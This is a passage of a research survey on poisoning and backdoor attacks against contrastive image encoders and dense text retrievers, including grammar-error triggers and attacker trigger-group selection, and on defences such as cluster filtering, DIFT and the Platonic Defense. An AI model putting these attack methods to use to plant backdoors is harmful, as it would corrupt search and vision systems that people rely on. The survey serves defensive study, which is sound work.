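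Hard negatives make search more accurate. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, a survey by Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), reports results on MS MARCO, a large collection of web queries. Each query scores one divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or zero if no correct passage is in the top ten. The average score was 0.261 with in-batch negatives, 0.299 with BM25 negatives and 0.330 when the retriever repeatedly searched for its own hardest negatives.

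This search also turns up false negatives, because annotators label only a few of the passages that answer a query. One estimate in the survey is that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages are relevant. A later system that filtered out suspected false negatives reached 0.370. The survey describes false negatives as contamination that can "poison the training data", but this contamination comes from gaps in labelling rather than from an attacker.

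Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, attacked a retriever of this type using grammar errors as the trigger. They introduced errors into 20% of the training queries and the passages that answer them, so each query kept its correct answer. The retriever learned to match text with errors to other text with errors. They then planted 10,000 passages containing errors among the 21 million that the search engine could return. The search engine may return one of these passages when a user makes a grammar mistake, but seldom does otherwise.

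The 0.048% poisoning rate in the abstract covers only the planted passages. The attacker must also alter a fifth of the labelled training pairs, far more than the image backdoors need. Under these conditions, 9% to 52% of queries with errors returned a planted passage in the top five results, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 1.5% of correctly written queries.

### What happens when the negatives change

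Long and colleagues varied the negatives on WebQuestions, a set of about 2,000 test questions. They also ran versions that removed all poisoned passages from the in-batch negatives but kept the rest of the poisoned training data. The figures below are for the top five results.

| Negatives per query | Correct passage found, clean queries | Planted passage found, clean queries | Planted passage found, queries with errors |
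|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 51.1% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 127 in-batch, poisoned ones removed | 46.4% | 1.0% | 8.4% |
| 63 in-batch and 64 hard | 60.9% | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| 63 in-batch, poisoned ones removed, and 64 hard | 58.0% | 7.2% | 50.1% |
| 128 hard | 60.2% | 14.5% | 59.9% |

The attack succeeded about 17 times as often with hard negatives alone as with in-batch negatives alone. Long and colleagues attribute this to the hard negatives coming mostly from clean text. When a poisoned query has only clean negatives, the correct passage is the only candidate with grammar errors, so the retriever can identify it by those errors. About a fifth of the other passages in a batch also contain errors, so a query with 127 in-batch negatives has about 25 wrong candidates with errors, and the loss pushes the query away from them.

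The runs with poisoned negatives removed support this explanation. In the mixed setting, removing them raised the attack's success from 10.3% to 50.1%. Clean queries also returned planted passages more often, because training no longer taught the retriever to keep clean queries away from text with errors.

The hardness of the negatives also seems to matter. After the removal in the setting with only in-batch negatives, the error was an equally reliable clue, yet the attack reached just 8.4%. This is probably because the topic alone usually identifies the right passage among easy negatives, so the errors add little. Hard negatives share the query's topic, so an additional clue helps more. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because removing poisoned passages also left the retriever with fewer negatives.

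This is the most direct evidence so far that negatives influence a backdoor, but it doesn't support the claim that false negatives cause one. The poisoned passages in a batch answer other questions, so they are true negatives, and their presence hinders the attack. Some of the BM25 negatives may be false, but both mixed runs used hard negatives from the same source, so false negatives among them can't easily explain the jump from 10.3% to 50.1%.

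The result fits the earlier argument that contrastive training pushes poisoned images apart, which makes a backdoor harder to learn. It also suggests that some forms of false-negative correction carry a risk, because a method that drops very similar negatives could stop poisoned samples from serving as negatives for one another. Long and colleagues did something close to this by hand.

Unlike SimCLR's positive pairs, the retriever's are chosen by people, and the attacker changes both halves of a pair. Long and colleagues also tested Contriever, a retriever first trained without labels. After 1,000 further training steps with poisoned data, it returned a planted passage in the top five for 8.9% of queries with errors, compared with 1.6% for a clean version. But the poisoned data was added only in this later stage, so the test doesn't show that the same attack would work during self-supervised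 training.

### Attacks that deliberately inject false negatives

An attack that deliberately plants false negatives in the training of a self-supervised encoder would support the claim most directly. Five differently worded searches of the preprint server arXiv found no attack described as working this way. The searches didn't cover the wider web, so one may exist elsewhere.

The closest candidates are the attacks described earlier from Liu et al., Chen et al., He et al. and Zhou et al., which all work mainly through positive pairs.

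*Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) comes closer to using crafted negatives. During training, it alters images to mislead the encoder and treats them as hard negatives, giving more weight to those that lie too close to other images. However, the person training the encoder alters the images to make it more resistant to such inputs, so this is a defence against adversarial examples, not a poisoning attack. The method also uses the correction from *Debiased Contrastive Learning* to reduce the influence of false negatives.

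The removal test from text search could show whether false negatives created by planted images damage image encoders. A researcher could train SimCLR twice on the same poisoned images, leaving the planted images out of the clean anchors' negatives the second time. The planted images would supply their own positive pairs in both runs. If the encoder were just as badly damaged in the second run, these false negatives could not be the cause.

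## Tests of defences, including false-negative correction

Researchers have tested many defences against poisoned contrastive encoders. Most search for poisoned images, repair the encoder or check its vectors, and do not change how negatives are chosen. The results are still relevant to false-negative correction, because one of the most effective repairs pushes suspicious images apart, whereas correction would stop training from pushing them apart.

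### Why defences built for supervised learning fail

In supervised learning, a label links the trigger to the target class, so a network can learn the trigger separately from what the images show. Contrastive training has no labels, so a poisoned image ends up near the target class only if the encoder keeps some features of the pictured object as well as those of the trigger.

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* calls this entanglement. To measure it, the researchers pooled 800 images from each class with 800 poisoned images and looked up the nearest neighbours of 1,000 other clean images from the target class. A group's entanglement ratio is the average share of these neighbours that belong to it. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, the ratio for poisoned images was about 31%, roughly the same as for the target class. In supervised backdoors, poisoned images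 were no more common among the neighbours than images from unrelated classes.

Many defences assume that a network learns poisoned images unusually fast or stores them in a separate place. The researchers tried several on CIFAR-10, using the same periodic trigger in both kinds of training:

| Defence | Warning sign | Supervised backdoor | SimCLR backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Loss falls early in training | 92.8% of poison found | 2.4% of poison found |
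| SCAn | A class looks like two mixed groups | 66.5% of poison found | 28.0% of poison found |
| Fine-pruning | Neurons stay idle on clean images | Attack fails after removing about 240 neurons | Attack fails only after removing almost all |
| Neural Cleanse | A class has an unusually small trigger (score above 2) | Score 1.47 | Score 0.72 |

Entanglement doesn't explain every failure here. Neural Cleanse also missed the supervised backdoor, and detected one only when the trigger was a patch (score 4.57). SCAn's disadvantage in contrastive training also narrowed with a patch. At a 2% false-positive rate, it found 76.7% of the poison in contrastive training and 85.5% in supervised training.

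Training a classifier on a different dataset didn't remove the backdoor either. When a SimCLR encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-100 data was used to classify CIFAR-10, accuracy was 53.3% on clean images and 18.1% on triggered ones.

### Filtering out dense clusters

Poisoned images lie much closer to one another than images of a clean class do, and the researchers used this to build a filter. They trained SimCLR on the poisoned data, grouped the resulting vectors with the DBSCAN clustering algorithm, removed the densest clusters and trained again. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, and clean accuracy was 82.1%.

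| Poisoning rate | Minimum samples setting | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

A filter has to find nearly all the poison to stop the attack. In the last row, the filter missed 55 of 2,500 poisoned images (2.2%). Those 55 images, about 0.1% of the original training set, were enough for the attack to succeed 59.8% of the time. Another clustering algorithm, OPTICS, found 99.6% of the poison at the 1% poisoning rate without removing any clean images, but took 1.5 hours instead of about ten seconds.

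The researchers also tried pruning the encoder without any data, by removing the channels whose output could change most in response to a small change in their input. This reduced attack success to 14.3% and left clean accuracy at 80.4%, but only a narrow range of settings worked. When used after a poor filter, pruning cut attack success from 43.8% to 12.6%.

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) presents PatchSearch, an earlier defence designed for patch triggers. It follows the same sequence of training, searching, removing and retraining.

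### DIFT

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT* (2026), moved the search for dense clusters into training itself, so that the trainer doesn't have to start again. DIFT (Density-Based Identification and Fine-Tuning) works as follows:

1. After each epoch, measure every image's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and select the images with the shortest distances, which lie in the densest regions.
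2. Compare these candidates with ten trusted clean images per class, called anchors. Compute each candidate's average distance to the anchors of every class and keep the smallest average.
3. Separate the candidates into two groups by this distance, and treat the group far from all classes as poisoned.
4. Repeat after later epochs, keeping only images that every round flags, until the set stops changing.
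5. Add images that resemble the flagged ones, using a method called label spreading.
6. Fine-tune the encoder on the flagged images to push them apart.
7. Remove these images from the training set, restart the learning-rate schedule and finish training.

For $n$ flagged images with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the fine-tuning loss in step 6 is

$$L_{\text{ft}} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\sqrt{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

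The first term rewards distance between flagged images. The second stops the vectors from growing without limit, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

Step 3 seems to conflict with entanglement because it relies on poisoned images lying far from every class. Both findings can hold if the poisoned images form a tight cluster beside the target class, closer to it than to any other class but further from it than a typical clean image is.

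The main tests used Li and colleagues' periodic trigger (CTRL) at a poisoning rate of 1%. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran the DBSCAN filter followed by retraining, with and without pruning.

| Dataset and method | Attack success, no defence | Filter | Filter and pruning | DIFT | Clean accuracy, no defence → DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% | 87.4% → 87.0% |
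| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 97.8% | 51.9% | 14.6% | 2.5% | 82.5% → 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 98.4% | 52.4% | 27.7% | 1.5% | 83.4% → 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% | 49.4% → 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo | 95.9% | 65.6% | 29.8% | 0.0% | 46.1% → 45.4% |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 96.0% | 63.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% | 48.9% → 47.9% |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% | 50.2% → 45.9% |
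| ImageNet-100, MoCo | 67.1% | 48.8% | 27.7% | 5.2% | 48.8% → 45.5% |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 53.8% | 41.6% | 22.3% | 3.6% | 49.0% → 44.6% |

DIFT removed almost all of the backdoor on the two CIFAR datasets. A ten-class classifier with 87% accuracy wrongly assigns about 1.4% of images from other classes to any given class, so an attack success rate of 2.0% is close to what we would expect from a clean encoder. On ImageNet-100 the equivalent error rate is about 0.5%, so some of the backdoor probably survived there, and clean accuracy also fell by three to four points.

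The fine-tuning step is essential. When Zhu and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time, so removing the poison partway through training didn't undo its effect on the encoder.

DIFT also offers a theoretical explanation for why poisoned images cluster, based on an upper limit on the distance between their vectors. This limit grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so it guarantees little for a real training run, and the measured clustering is better evidence. The main tests don't include an attacker who knows about DIFT and tries to keep poisoned images near the target class but away from one another. The anchors also require labels, 1,000 for a dataset with 100 classes.

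Another repair is to train a new model to imitate the backdoored one on clean data. Zhou and colleagues tried this against their attack on contrastive clustering, using a small number of unlabelled images. It restored much of the ability to cluster triggered images, but the trigger still had some effect.

### Checking vectors at test time

Someone who downloads an encoder usually can't inspect its training data. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the suspect encoder's vectors with those of other encoders that the user trusts. It is named after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large, independently trained models come to represent the world in similar ways. If the suspect encoder places a panda image containing the attacker's trigger among trucks, while the trusted encoders place it among pandas, the disagreement is a warning that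 the suspect encoder may have been poisoned.

Encoders have different coordinate systems, so their vectors can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues trained a network on clean images to judge whether a vector from the suspect encoder and a set of reference vectors came from the same image. It gives each combination a score, called its energy, which is low for a match. They proved that, for the ideal score $E^*$,

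$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*] \geq I(Z^{s}; Z^{r})$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the suspect encoder's vector $Z^s$ and the reference vectors $Z^r$. The more the encoders agree on clean images, the easier a mismatch is to detect. But a mismatch here means a vector from another image drawn at random. An attacker can choose where triggered images go, so the theorem doesn't guarantee detection of a backdoor.

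To repair suspicious vectors, a second network learns to remove random noise from the suspect encoder's vectors with the help of the reference vectors. At test time, it moves a suspicious vector step by step towards one that fits the references.

The main tests covered seven backdoor attacks on DINO encoders for ImageNet and used two reference encoders, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2. Repair reduced the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, to 77.47%. On image-text encoders, average attack success fell to zero, and accuracy was 54.8% on triggered images and 64.0% on clean ones.

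The undefended results matter for the debate about negatives because DINO trains without them. The seven attacks averaged a 99.18% success rate, so each succeeded at least 94% of the time. However, the paper's attacker controls the encoder's training, and two of the attacks manipulate training directly, so the average doesn't measure what planted images alone could do.

The defence depends heavily on its references. In a separate test with four reference encoders, Chen and colleagues let the attacker fool some of them as well:

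| References fooled | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 only | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 only | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

A user who trusts two strong encoders could use them directly and discard the suspect one. The repaired vector for a triggered image probably gets most of its information about the image from the reference encoders, because the backdoor has replaced most of the original content. The method is more useful when other software already depends on the suspect encoder's vectors.

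Other test-time defences try to rebuild the image from its vector. If a trigger has given a panda image a truck's vector, the rebuilt image should look like a truck. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trained a decoder to do this. In the tests of the Platonic Defense, *DeDe* reduced attack success but lost most of the clean accuracy. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) instead used a pretrained image generator and compared the original and rebuilt images in the vector space of a reference encoder. Comparing pixels would be unreliable, because two images of the same thing can differ greatly in viewpoint and layout. *DEFUSE* reports better detection than earlier methods for both image-only and image-text encoders.

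*DEFUSE* also warns that an earlier detector's density test doesn't work for image-only contrastive encoders. That detector looks for local outliers, whereas DIFT looks for unusually dense groups, so the warning doesn't contradict DIFT's results.

### Defences against availability attacks

Contrastive Poisoning adds noise to most or all of the images, so there is no small group of bad ones to remove. Instead, He and colleagues tried to destroy the noise during training. Their best method, matrix completion, randomly drops a quarter of each image's pixels and fills them in from the overall pattern of the rest. It does this by treating the image as a matrix and discarding half of its singular values, which keeps broad structure but loses fine detail, probably including the faint noise.

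They tested the defences on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, which reached 91.8% accuracy on clean data:

| Defence | Noise per image | Noise per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 68.9% |
| Cutout (blank out a square) | 47.7% | 75.0% |
| Weak random noise | 54.1% | 90.3% |
| Strong random noise | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial training | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Matrix completion | 85.6% | 88.2% |

Matrix completion averaged 86.9% accuracy, about five points below training on clean data. Class-wise noise, the version that carried over best between training methods, was also easy to cancel, since weak random noise restored accuracy to 90.3%.

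These tests used poison made without knowledge of the defence. An attacker could try adding matrix completion to the image transformations that the noise is designed to withstand. The paper doesn't report such an attack.

The strongest attack on CIFAR-10 harmed MoCo and BYOL less than SimCLR because their slow moving-average encoders, also called momentum encoders, gave partial protection. He and colleagues suggest that the noise is weaker against these encoders because it has to make two views look alike to two different networks.

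A momentum encoder helps mainly against an attacker who didn't expect one. Per-image noise made with SimCLR worked poorly against MoCo, while noise made with MoCo harmed both methods about equally, reducing SimCLR to 54.9%. Momentum encoders also didn't stop backdoors in the DIFT experiments, where undefended MoCo and BYOL had attack success rates of nearly 98% or higher on CIFAR-10.

### Would false-negative correction stop a poisoner?

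A search of arXiv found no tests of false-negative correction as a defence against poisoning, though some may exist. The reasoning in the rest of this section is therefore untested, and its numbers come from illustrative calculations.

Dropping suspicious negatives should weaken an attack that relies on them. Gupta and colleagues' adaptive cancellation would drop the near-copy that took 47% of the softmax in the earlier example. An attacker who knew the method's final threshold of 0.7 could place the near-copy just below it, but the near-copy would then take only about 11% of the softmax.

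Methods that drop a fixed number of negatives are easier to overwhelm. If an attacker poisons 0.5% of the data, an anchor in a SimCLR batch of 512 would have about five near-copies among its negatives, together accounting for 82% of the softmax. If the method dropped the two closest negatives, as Huynh and colleagues did in one test on clean data, the other three would still account for 73%.

The debiased loss has a different weakness, which is its fixed estimate of how common each class is. With 1,000 equal classes, that estimate is 0.1%. If the attacker adds 0.5% poison resembling one class, the class's real share rises to about 0.6%. For anchors from that class, the loss then corrects for only about one in six of the false negatives.

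Raising the estimate wouldn't necessarily help, because the simplest debiased loss only rescales an anchor's whole gradient. With five near-copies at a similarity of 0.9, one natural false negative at 0.7 and a temperature of 0.1, the scaling factor is about 1.2, so the planted images would push about 20% harder than under InfoNCE. With the correct estimate of 0.6%, the subtraction would exceed the whole sum over negatives. The loss would reach its lower limit and the anchor would contribute almost nothing to training. The planted images would stop pushing, but the encoder would also learn little from real images of the attacked class.

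A separate estimate for each anchor could in principle adjust to the attack, but the trainer would have to obtain it from trusted data because the training set contains the poison.

Dropping negatives could even help a backdoor attacker, as Long and colleagues' text-search experiment suggests. If a shared trigger gave poisoned images a similarity of 0.9 to one another, a rule that drops all negatives above 0.7 would stop the loss from pushing them apart. DIFT's crucial repair step instead pushes suspected poison apart.

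Some attackers already choose images that a correction method would be likely to flag. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, studied an attacker who has no labels and so can't simply pick images of one class. Their attacker runs the images through a trained encoder and looks for a group whose members are similar to one another but different from everything else. For each image $x$, they take its $M$ nearest images as a possible group $P_x$ and compute

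$$\sum_{x^+\in P_x} f(x)^{\top}f(x^+) - \sum_{x'\in N_x} f(x)^{\top}f(x')$$

where $N_x$ contains the $M$ most similar images outside the group. The attacker adds the trigger to the group with the highest score. Most of its members tend to share a class, so they are likely to be false negatives for one another. A correction method that drops similar negatives would stop pushing these images apart, which is what the attacker wants.

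Attraction carries a greater risk because it turns flagged images into positives. Suppose a planted image has a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor and is the only negative that the method flags. FNC's attraction loss would give it a target of 50%, the same as the true positive. At a temperature of 0.1, the planted image has about 1.6% of the softmax probability, so training would pull it towards the anchor with almost half the maximum strength. Attraction would let an attacker create a false positive pair from two separate pictures, whereas in SimCLR both halves normally need to be in one picture.

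No method that changes only the negatives can remove a false positive pair that the attacker has planted directly. Such methods may achieve little, since BYOL has no negatives and the periodic trigger still succeeded against it 98.4% of the time in the DIFT experiments. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* reports a lower success rate for the same trigger with BYOL, 61.5% compared with 98.3% for SimCLR, but even the lower rate is a serious backdoor. Contrastive Poisoning also harmed BYOL badly, so false-negative correction is unlikely to stop availability attacks of that kind.

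A trainer who wants the accuracy gains from correction could first filter out dense clusters, then drop suspected false negatives without treating them as positives. Researchers could test whether dropping them is safe by repeating Cai and colleagues' experiment, which used labels to delete every same-class negative, on a training set with a known backdoor. Because labels would identify the false negatives, detection errors would not affect the comparison. If attack success rose, even perfect false-negative removal would make that backdoor worse.
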